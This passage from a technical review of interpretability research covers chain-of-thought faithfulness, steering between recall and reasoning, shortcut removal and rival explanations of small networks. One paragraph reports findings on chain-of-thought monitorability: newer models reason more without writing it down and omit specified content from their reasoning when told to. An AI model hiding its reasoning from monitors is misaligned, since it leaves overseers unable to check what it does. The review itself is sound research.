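| DialoGPT-large | 0.014 | 1.9% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
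| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0% |

The small Phi model trained for reasoning scores higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times its size. On ten questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, the index never exceeded 0.01. On 20 school maths problems, DialoGPT-large averaged about 0.37, with five scores of zero and a maximum of 0.87. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models often bypass the reasoning they write.

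The experiments don't support that conclusion well, because the models hadn't written the reasoning. For StrategyQA, the reasoning consisted of facts and hints from the dataset. For TruthfulQA, it was only the sentence "Let's think step by step", which contains nothing for an answer to rely on. The maths problems came with worked solutions, and the same DialoGPT model scored far higher on them than the 0.014 it scored on StrategyQA.

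The patch may also hide the model's reliance on the written reasoning. In the shorter TruthfulQA prompt, the answer follows the question directly, so it occupies the positions that hold the reasoning in the longer prompt. The patch would insert states that contain the answer, which could raise the answer's probability, and the formula counts any rise as zero. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low index at one layer doesn't prove a bypass, because earlier layers may already have moved the information to other positions.

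### Replaying one model's reasoning in another

Researchers can also test the role of the text by giving a model a complete chain of thought that another model wrote. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, did this with successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with publicly released intermediate training stages. The early version had learned from example answers, and the final version had also trained on preferences between answers and on rewards for answers that a program can check.

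Both versions wrote out their reasoning for 100 sums of two- or four-digit numbers. Dalton then gave each version its own reasoning and the other's, cut off just before the final answer. The table shows how many sums they got right.

| Version that answers | No reasoning | Reasoning from the early version | Reasoning from the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 99 | 89 | 96 |
| Final | 98 | 91 | 95 |

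Accuracy depended more on which version had written the reasoning than on which version read it. The most informative cases are ten sums that both versions got right without reasoning, but for which the early version's written reasoning led to a wrong answer. When given that reasoning, the early version repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums, and the final version gave it on seven. This is strong evidence that written reasoning can affect the answer. It doesn't show that the models recalculated anything from the text, since they may have copied a result already stated there.

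The same text can temporarily make a model worse at giving the answer. When Dalton supplied only the first two-thirds of the reasoning and then asked for the answer, accuracy was between 17 and 22 percent. On a harder set of four- and six-digit sums, the models often answered correctly before any reasoning, did much worse partway through and improved again near the end. Halfway through, at most 19 percent of runs for any pairing of writer and reader had reached a correct answer that stayed correct. Dalton cautions that the models haven't necessarily lost the answer, because an unfinished calculation may make them more likely to output a partial result. But the early correct answers don't show that the model has settled on an answer and is only writing a justification for it.

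Blocking attention to parts of the reasoning showed the same kind of redundancy as the two copies of "511". In column addition, one statement often produces a carry and the next one uses it. Blocking only the statement that uses the carry disrupted the sum only slightly more than blocking a random statement. When Dalton blocked both statements, the final version's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 53.6 percent, while blocking a random pair lowered it to 78.6 percent. Other digits changed too, so the lost carry can't explain the whole effect.

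### When a model needs its written steps

Adding short numbers is easy by the direct route. The argument that written reasoning is often necessary applies to problems with more steps that depend on earlier ones. If a model finishes one step in too late a layer, no layers remain for the next, as happened in the small models trained on made-up facts. When a model writes down the intermediate result, it enters the network again at the first layer, so all the layers are available for the next step.

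Some experiments fit this account closely. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), a transformer trained with written steps succeeded on a two-hop task that one trained without them failed. Interventions on the successful model showed that its answer depended on the written steps in sequence. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024), probes could not detect the answer to a multi-step arithmetic problem when the model had just read it. They could detect partial results only as the model wrote its reasoning. This alone doesn't rule out an early answer, but it is what we would expect if the model needs to write the steps. Removing J-space contents also hurt Claude's performance on word problems much less when it wrote out its steps.

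Kang and colleagues accept that reasoning is likely to matter more on harder tasks, citing work by Scott Emmons and colleagues. They still expect some justification after the fact, because each step of a hard problem can be easy by itself. A model may need the whole chain but still be able to predict many of its steps without reading the previous one.

Models differ in how hard a problem they can solve without written working, and the limit has risen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with maths problems, measuring difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems of about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached at most about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill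 and colleagues write that several properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the ability to reason without writing partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better, as measured by lower perplexity, also reason better without writing. Some changes in architecture also help. A looped transformer passes through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more steps that each build on the last before the model has to write anything. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, as draganover (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

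These results narrow the range of problems for which written reasoning is necessary, but they don't show that a model ignores its reasoning when it does write. The AISI test measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and a model can manage without a route that it normally uses, as the dual-route models did when they still answered most questions with their channel cut. A model that needs to write some steps may also leave out others that influence its answer. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

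## Attempts to move a model from recall or a shortcut to reasoning

If a model can either recall an answer or work it out, researchers may be able to push it from one route to the other. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the residual stream that separates reasoning questions from recall questions. Steering models one way along it raised their scores on reasoning questions, and steering them the other way raised their scores on recall questions. They conclude that the direction controls the balance between reasoning and recall, but most of their evidence is about accuracy, which can change without a shift in that balance.

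### One direction for two kinds of question

Hong and colleagues began with two sets of questions. The reasoning set contains questions such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", and the recall set contains questions such as "What is the capital city of the USA?" At each layer, they took the state h at the last token of every question and computed

r = (average h over reasoning questions) − (average h over recall questions)

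The questions came from five datasets. The reasoning set included GSM8K, which contains school maths problems in English, and MGSM, which contains such problems in ten other languages. The recall set included PopQA, which contains factual questions about people and things, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, contains both kinds of question, so Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o score each one from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning) and split them at 0.5.

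To steer a model, they added αr to the state of every question token at one layer. They chose α using validation questions and tested it on other questions, always steering towards reasoning on the reasoning datasets and towards recall on the recall datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

| Dataset | Llama 3 (8B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Mistral (7B) | OLMo 2 (7B) |
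|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, recall part | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
| C-Eval, humanities | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |

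The average gain was almost 8 percentage points on each part of MMLU-Pro, but only 1 to 3 points on the other four datasets. These are base models, not trained to follow instructions, so part of the MMLU-Pro gain may come from steering helping them state one of the ten options clearly. OLMo 2 scored 11.3 percent on the reasoning part before steering, barely above chance.

The table shows only the results of steering in the direction that should help. On three datasets, Hong and colleagues also varied α in both directions. Steering towards reasoning raised accuracy on GSM8K, while steering towards recall raised accuracy on the recall part of MMLU-Pro. So the vector doesn't simply make the models better or worse at everything.

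They also collected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 got wrong and whose position along the direction did not match GPT-4o's score. Steering each one towards the side that matched the score raised accuracy from 0 to 21 percent. Accuracy could not fall, since every answer was wrong beforehand, and picking at random from the other nine options would have corrected about 11 percent.

### What the direction may have picked up

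Under its instructions, GPT-4o adds 0.5 to a question's score if the question contains numbers and 0.3 for each calculation step. An example in the instructions, a legal question that takes several steps of reasoning, gets only 0.35 because it belongs to the humanities. The direction may therefore partly separate questions that involve calculation from those that don't. Hong and colleagues report that when three of the researchers scored 100 questions by the same instructions, their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT-4o's. This shows that GPT-4o applied the instructions consistently, but not that the resulting scores measure reasoning.

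Hong and colleagues argue that the direction doesn't depend on superficial vocabulary, because it separates the two kinds of question across subjects, formats and languages. This is good evidence against the idea that the direction detects particular English words, but weaker evidence against the idea that it detects numbers, which appear in maths problems in every language.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured how well simpler features separate maths questions from factual ones. A single internal direction in Qwen3-0.6B classified 99.75 percent of 400 questions correctly. A classifier using only which words each question contained got 96 percent right, so a researcher could separate the questions almost as well without looking inside the model. In an earlier comparison of two datasets, question length alone gave 96.5 percent accuracy, which fell to 65 percent once Nabi matched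 the lengths.

Nabi also compared the model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. A direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but its average cosine similarity with the original direction was only 0.45. A similarity of 1 would mean no change, and two unrelated directions in this model would have a similarity close to 0. The change matters for methods like the one in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), which computes the direction before reinforcement learning and uses it throughout training to judge whether a response leans towards reasoning. The remaining similarity suggests the old direction isn't useless, but Nabi did no steering, so it is unclear whether the old direction would still affect the answers.

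### Ruling out confidence, style and effort

Steering could improve maths scores without changing the model's internal route to the answer. Hong and colleagues let the models write up to 200 tokens per answer, so a steered model might write out more steps, sound more like a worked solution or commit to an answer sooner. Other steering experiments have produced each kind of change. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found that steering changed how often models backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested examples. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), steering along a confidence direction shortened responses by 8 to 20 percent and slightly lowered accuracy.

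*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering a model in a random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths. The intended direction had a much larger effect, which supported the experiment's conclusion. Most of the gains that Hong and colleagues report are smaller than these random shifts. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a random-direction control would have been useful in their experiments.

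The table lists controls that would help to identify a change of route, and which of them Hong and colleagues report.

| Control | What it would test | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Steer in the opposite direction | Whether the vector improves everything | On three datasets |
| Steer along random directions of the same size | Whether any push would do | No |
| Steer along a confidence direction | Whether confidence explains the gain | No |
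| Fix the length of the answer, or ask for it immediately | Whether extra written work explains the gain | No |
| Check whether the vector directly raises the scores of typical "reasoning" words | Whether it mainly changes style | No |
| Change the numbers in familiar problems | Whether the model recalls old answers | Yes, but only accuracy |
| Swap an intermediate value, with and without steering | Whether the answer depends more on that value | No |

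The check on typical words comes from *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), which describes a vector that makes models write "Wait" more often. The researchers compared this vector with several others and confirmed that it didn't just directly raise the scores of words like "Wait".

The most relevant test by Hong and colleagues used GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 new versions, with changed numbers, of each of 100 GSM8K problems. Steering the models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on the new versions than on GSM8K itself, where a small amount of steering slightly raised accuracy. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could recall some of its answers.

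That would explain the result, but the result could also occur if the new problems were more sensitive to any disturbance. The wrong answers would be more informative. Suppose the answer to the original problem is 18 and the answer to the new version is 24. A model that recalls the original should answer 18, and steering it towards reasoning should change this to 24. Checking for this change would help distinguish recall from calculation, but Hong and colleagues report only how many answers were correct.

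A more direct test would patch an intermediate value. If steering moved a two-hop question from direct recall to the compositional route, replacing the intermediate country in the model's state should change the answer more often with steering than without it. This test would also need random directions as a control, because strong steering can create unnatural states and activate pathways that are normally idle.

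*Generalization or Memorization* steers the model more selectively. It uses a probe to estimate how much the model is relying on memorisation at a given moment, then steers it towards generalisation. Here too, the reported gains in consistency and factual accuracy don't show whether the model is generalising unless someone has checked what the new answers depend on.

### Neurons that switch between two answers

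Training a model so that recall and reasoning lead to different answers makes its route visible in the output. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this with two tasks in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*. In the first, the model is told that Vicky and Rose are both eagles and that Rose is crimson, and is then asked for Vicky's colour. The prompt implies "crimson", but in training Vicky had often been red. In the second, the model adds four numbers, but it was trained to output a random code instead of the sum when the last two are a memorised pair, such as 91 and 497.

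They trained GPT-2 models from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 (3B), stopping when each model gave both kinds of answer. Then they looked for pairs of nearly identical prompts that produced different behaviour. Reordering the sentences about Vicky and Rose, for example, could change the answer from "red" to "crimson". For each neuron, they calculated the average difference in activity between the two behaviours. To steer the model, they shifted the activity of the neurons most strongly correlated with the behaviour by a multiple of this difference. The table shows how often the answer switched as intended.

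| Model and task | From memorised to reasoned | From reasoned to memorised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, colours | 83.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-2, addition | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.2, colours | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.2, addition | 92.3% | 66.7% |

These results are stronger evidence than a gain in accuracy, because the answers "crimson" and "red" come from different sources. But they don't show that the model stopped computing one answer and started computing the other. The neurons differed most in the later layers, where they might only select between two answers that earlier layers had already computed. The models' answers were also easy to change, since reordering a prompt could be enough.

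The random control doesn't help much because it broke the models. Huang and colleagues shifted the same number of randomly chosen neurons by random amounts, up to the largest shift in the real intervention, and every output then matched neither behaviour. A gentler control would show whether random shifts can also switch a model from one behaviour to the other.

The neurons didn't act as a general switch for memorisation either. When Huang and colleagues used the addition neurons on the colour task, 65.9 percent of memorised answers became reasoned ones, but only 22.8 percent of reasoned answers became memorised ones. Neurons from the colour task had little effect on addition, where the figures were 15.4 and 9.3 percent respectively.

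### Memorised answers that depend on reasoning

A switch between two routes makes sense only if the routes are reasonably separate. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested for this separation in *Reason to Rote* by training small transformers on four-digit addition with wrong answers in 5 percent of the training examples. One example was 3012 + 2473 = 7143, where the correct sum is 5485. The model has to memorise such an example to reproduce its wrong answer. They did the same with two-hop questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?"

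The addition model learned the rule first. After about 4,000 training steps, it answered nearly all the corrupted sums correctly, although its training data contained only wrong answers to them. It then gradually memorised those wrong answers, while still adding new numbers correctly.

Du and colleagues compared two explanations of how the finished model both adds and recalls memorised answers. On corrupted sums, it might skip the addition and look up the memorised answer, or it might add the numbers and then override the result. They used the logit lens to read the first digit of the answer from the model's layers. On corrupted sums, the third of the four layers gave the correct digit about 50 percent of the time and the memorised digit about 10 percent. The final layer gave the correct digit about 0 percent of the time and the memorised digit about 100 percent. The model evidently still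 does much of the addition before it outputs the memorised answer.

This alone doesn't show that the memorised answer depends on the addition, since later layers might not use the correct digit. The two-hop task provides better evidence. If Adam's mentor is Drew, a model that has memorised the wrong answer to the whole question could give that answer without identifying Drew. But when Du and colleagues removed the directions that a probe could use to identify the mentor, the model also became much less likely to give its memorised answers. The effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions, which suggests that other information contributes to the memory too.

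In the addition model, memorisation changed the activity of some neurons only slightly. One neuron responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation for 3536 + 4028 (7564) fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after the model memorised the wrong answer 6108, but its overall pattern on other sums stayed largely the same. When Du and colleagues restored the later layers' activations from before memorisation, the model mostly lost the memorised answers but still added new numbers correctly.

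A simpler intervention also restored the correct sum. When the researchers wrote the correct first digit after the equals sign, the model completed the rest almost perfectly. A single token could move the model from a memorised answer to a calculated one, probably because the calculation was already available.

In these results, the memorised answer partly depends on the same intermediate as the reasoned one, so suppressing reasoning also damages recall. This is evidence against two cleanly separate routes with a switch between them. A single scale from recall to reasoning doesn't describe this well either, because a model can do both at once.

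The result may not apply to recall of facts that don't follow from a rule, such as the capital of France. Du and colleagues studied exceptions to a rule that the model had already learned, which gave it mechanisms it could reuse. They found the same sequence of correct and memorised answers in a larger model with 0.5 billion parameters, but they also trained that model from scratch on addition, so it isn't known how often pretrained models store facts in this way.

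### Moving an image classifier off a shortcut

Before these experiments, researchers had tried to change what a network relies on by changing its weights. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers that could use either the object in a picture or a planted cue. In one dataset, each class, such as planes or cats, had a tiny box in a different place, so a network could classify the images from the box's position alone.

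To find out whether a network used the cue (a box) or the object, the researchers changed each separately. If they moved the box at random and accuracy collapsed, the network had relied on the box. If they kept the box but replaced a plane with a cat, a network that still answered "plane" was following the box. This is like a separating test, except that the researchers change the input instead of an internal state.

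They then asked how networks that use the cue relate to networks that use the object. All the weights of a network together form a point θ in a space with millions of dimensions. Training looks for points with a low loss, which is a measure of how badly the network does on the training data. Between two trained networks θ₁ and θ₂, one can draw a straight line

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

where t runs from 0 to 1. Each point on the line is a network with a mixture of the two sets of weights. If the loss stays low all the way, the two networks are connected by a straight low-loss path. If it rises in between, there is a barrier.

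Lubana and colleagues found curved low-loss paths between networks that used the cue and networks that used the object, but no straight ones, even after matching up equivalent neurons. They conjecture that two networks without a straight low-loss path must differ in which changes to the input they ignore, and they proved this for a simple network. Juneja and colleagues independently found a similar pattern in language models in 2022.

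This suggested why ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a shortcut. When Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned a network on images without the cue, using a small or medium step size, it usually stayed connected to the original by a straight low-loss path and continued to rely on the cue when one was present. Their alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately puts a barrier between the new network and the old one. It minimises

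L = L_clean + L_barrier + L_invariance / K

where K is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary loss on images without the cue. The second is

L_barrier = average over t of |1 − loss on cue images at θ(t)|

with θ(t) on the line between the new weights and the original ones. This term is small when the loss along the line is close to 1, so it pushes the new network to the other side of a barrier. That makes the network different, but doesn't determine what it will use instead. The third term therefore pulls together the average internal states for images of the same class with and without the cue, so that the network learns to ignore it.

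The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium step size. Both used 2,500 images without cues. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and CIFAR-100 has a hundred. The percentage after each name is the share of the original training images that contained the cue. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it is the class that the cue indicates, so a low score is better.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 (60%), ordinary | CIFAR-10 (60%), new method | CIFAR-100 (90%), ordinary | CIFAR-100 (90%), new method |
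|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 75.7% | 74.1% | 25.2% | 28.5% |
| Cue agrees with object | 98.4% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 72.9% |
| Cue placed at random | 23.6% | 73.4% | 9.8% | 23.2% |
| Object replaced, cue kept | 83.4% | 8.8% | 57.9% | 46.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the two networks are almost equally accurate on images without a cue. When the cue and the object disagree, the ordinary network follows the cue in 83.4 percent of cases, while the network using the new method does so no more often than chance. The new method works much less well on CIFAR-100, where nearly all the original training images had the cue, and the network still follows the cue 46 percent of the time.

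Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if their predictions are unaffected by the same changes to the input. By this definition, the fine-tuning changed the mechanism on CIFAR-10. But two networks that both rely on the object and not the box could still recognise the object through quite different internal computations.

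## When two routes count as two

So far, the routes have included groups of attention heads, numbers in a written calculation and pathways that researchers planted. The table compares these cases, and its last column shows whether the state the researchers produced also occurs in ordinary runs.

| Case | Routes | How researchers switched or separated them | What changed | Does this state occur in ordinary runs? |
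|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions in Llama 3 (3B) | Through an intermediate fact, or directly | Patched the intermediate | The score of the answer that fits the new intermediate rose slightly | No, though both routes probably do |
| Names in a list | Position, word and pointer | Pointed each signal at a different group | Answers followed position at the ends of long lists and a mixture in the middle | No, the signals normally agree |
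| Language of a passage in Claude | Through the J-space, or in another form | Swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space | Claude named French but continued the passage in Spanish | No, though each route does |
| Modules with one channel | Relaying a finished answer, or looking up a name | Changed the training data | One model passed on the donor's answer, the other computed a hybrid | Yes, each model uses its route on ordinary inputs |
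| Modules with two connections | The channel and a second connection | Set one or both to zero | Accuracy fell sharply only without both | Partly, since half the training examples had an empty channel |
| Mary and John in GPT-2 small | Primary and backup heads | Removed the primary heads | Backup heads contributed more to the answer | No, though backup heads always contribute a little |
| Planted pathways | The model's own mechanism and planted units | Patched the state so that it activated the units | The answer changed through the planted units | No |
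| Written sums | The written number, or other numbers in the text | Changed one digit | The next sum usually ignored the change | Rarely, since the edit makes the text contradict itself |
| Steering towards reasoning | Recall and calculation | Added a direction to the state | Accuracy rose, but nobody showed a change of route | Unknown |
| Pictures with a planted box | The box and the object | Fine-tuned the weights | One classifier stopped following the box | Yes, in the new network |

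### Four relations between routes

In some of these cases, the input determines which route a model uses. Claude puts the length of a line into the J-space when a question asks for it, but not when it only has to break the line. In other cases, several routes act together on one answer, as position, word and pointer do in a list of names. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites another example, from research on Llama 2 (7B). As that model reasons in writing, several pathways write the answer token at the same time, drawing on different parts of the text: the question, the worked examples and the model's own reasoning.

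A backup, such as the extra name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, contributes little until another component stops working. An intervention can also create a route by causing a pathway to determine the answer even though it has no effect on ordinary inputs.

A single experiment often can't tell these relations apart. Suppose that route A supplies the answer on some input and that B is another possible route. Under ideal conditions, two ablations and a patch would give these results:

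| Relation | Remove A | Remove B | Put new content into B while A works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input selects A over B | Answer lost | No change | Little change |
| A and B act together | Answer weaker but often intact | Answer weaker but often intact | Answer shifts |
| B is a backup for A | Answer mostly intact | No change | Little change |
| The intervention creates B | Answer lost | No change | Answer shifts |

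By the test in the last column, the modules with two connections used both routes, although they lost few answers when either was missing.

These comparisons have to use the same input throughout. If blocking a route ruins half the answers in a test set, that route may contribute to every answer, or it may handle half the inputs alone. A route that is inactive on every test prompt may respond to a rare input nobody tried, so researchers can call a route "created" only relative to the inputs they tested.

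### Adding numbers on a circle

The table above assumes that A and B are different routes rather than two descriptions of the same one. This can be hard to establish even for a task as simple as modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on such sums with 59 numbers instead of 12, and concluded that different networks had learned different algorithms.

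Both algorithms first place each number on a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their coordinates, the cosine and sine of these angles, are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).

The clock algorithm adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 · 0 − (−0.87) · 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the place of the number 1.

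The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. For 7 + 6, whose answer is also 1, the midpoint is (−0.93, −0.25), at 195°, and doubling gives 390°, the same position as 30°. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

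An MLP can easily compute the absolute values that the pizza algorithm needs. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can supply.

The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, but both midpoints are at the centre. If w is the angle of one step, the score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c is

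clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 1 for equal numbers and 0 for opposite ones.

Networks can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Zhong and colleagues tested this on a network whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight. It got 32.8 percent of sums right with only one circle left and 91.4 percent with three, while a network with ordinary attention got 100 percent with three. In the equal-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in each circle's scores, and the clock formula explained 75 percent.

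### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both kinds of network implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

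In the networks, each neuron works with one circle and responds to a set of answers that includes the right one. The sets from different circles overlap at the right answer, so it gets the highest total score. The match with the theorem is approximate because 59 is prime, with no smaller factors to divide by.

McCracken and colleagues model the total score as a sum of cosines, one for each circle. They prove that m randomly chosen circles are enough, with probability at least ρ, if

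m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here n is the number of possible answers, and "enough" means the right answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's by more than a fraction δ of the right answer's score. For n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 3.3, so four circles are enough. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that run the same search algorithm, one using a linked list and the other a queue.

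*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later cast doubt on whether trained networks use the clock. The team downloaded one trained network of each type that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to each network's MLP neurons. In both networks, the inputs formed the same disc of midpoints, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation. The team found similar patterns in hundreds of newly trained networks, across both kinds of attention. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

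This is strong evidence that the two types of network begin the calculation in the same way, but they still differ in other respects. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning less dependence. The value was 0.17 for the equal-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. With only one circle left, the equal-attention network failed completely at certain distances, while the ordinary one was equally accurate at all distances.

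A researcher who wants to predict these failures needs to treat the networks as different, but one description may be enough for someone who wants to know how they combine circles. Whether two routes count as two therefore depends partly on which interventions' effects the researcher needs to predict. A single description can also be too broad to be useful, because almost any two correct algorithms are alike if one leaves out enough detail.

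Tasks that look different can also share a mechanism. Llama 3.1 (8B) adds plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours with the same 28 neurons in one layer, according to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026).

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In a very small network, researchers can count how many explanations pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

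They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the task alone. They tested every possible part and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Next they tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a simple logical operation that fits its activity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are true. The neuron computes OR if any activity above 0.25 counts as "true", but AND if the threshold is 0.75. Choices like this gave an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

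Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms achieved perfect scores, with a combined total of 159 different placements in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four operations.

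These counts overstate the number of rival routes. A circuit that computes XOR when it runs alone may not be what the intact network uses, and 85 circuits drawn from so few neurons must overlap heavily. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed interchange tests. But with two true-or-false inputs, rival algorithms could give different results in only a few cases.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets researchers predict and control the network. They note that defenders of DAS argued similarly in the dispute over dormant directions. The reply is reasonable when the goal is control, but not when a researcher wants to know how the network works in ordinary runs.

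### When the alignment map does the work

In larger networks, interchange tests usually depend on an alignment map, a reversible function, such as the rotation in DAS, that converts an internal state into the coordinates that researchers patch. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five assumptions:

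- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so it loses no information about them.
- At every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to line up with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because each state still identifies the whole input. A complicated enough map can turn every patched combination into a state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. A researcher might then attribute to the network a computation that the map performs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions about distinct inputs and reachable outputs can fail.

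They also trained flexible maps to see whether such matches arise in practice. One experiment used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and tested an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the order of the names. Untrained Pythia models of every tested size matched this algorithm perfectly. These models couldn't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that can do it.

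Allowing only linear maps restored much of the difference between trained and untrained models. In Pythia (410M), the score with linear maps roughly followed the model's progress on the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear maps scored much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible maps scored almost perfectly in all three.

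Linear maps aren't a complete solution, because networks may store some variables nonlinearly. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

Testing a map on new material is another safeguard. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names scored poorly on another, so a perfect score on familiar names can come from a map that has memorised how to handle them. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that researchers can learn one from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

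### Different circuits that do the same thing

A model can have many possible circuits without having many mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. After a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model should produce D. They used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixed control set. They ran the circuit search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The search removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output.

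At first, the models seemed to handle rare and common words differently. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5 percent of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6 percent for circuits from different bands. Circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1 percent of the more common words right, while circuits from the more common bands got 71.7 percent of the rarer words right.

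But connections that appeared in only one band's circuits helped with every band. In the largest model, adding them to the connections common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others. Three searches within the same band also gave different circuits. Only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three, yet the circuits performed almost equally well on one another's data.

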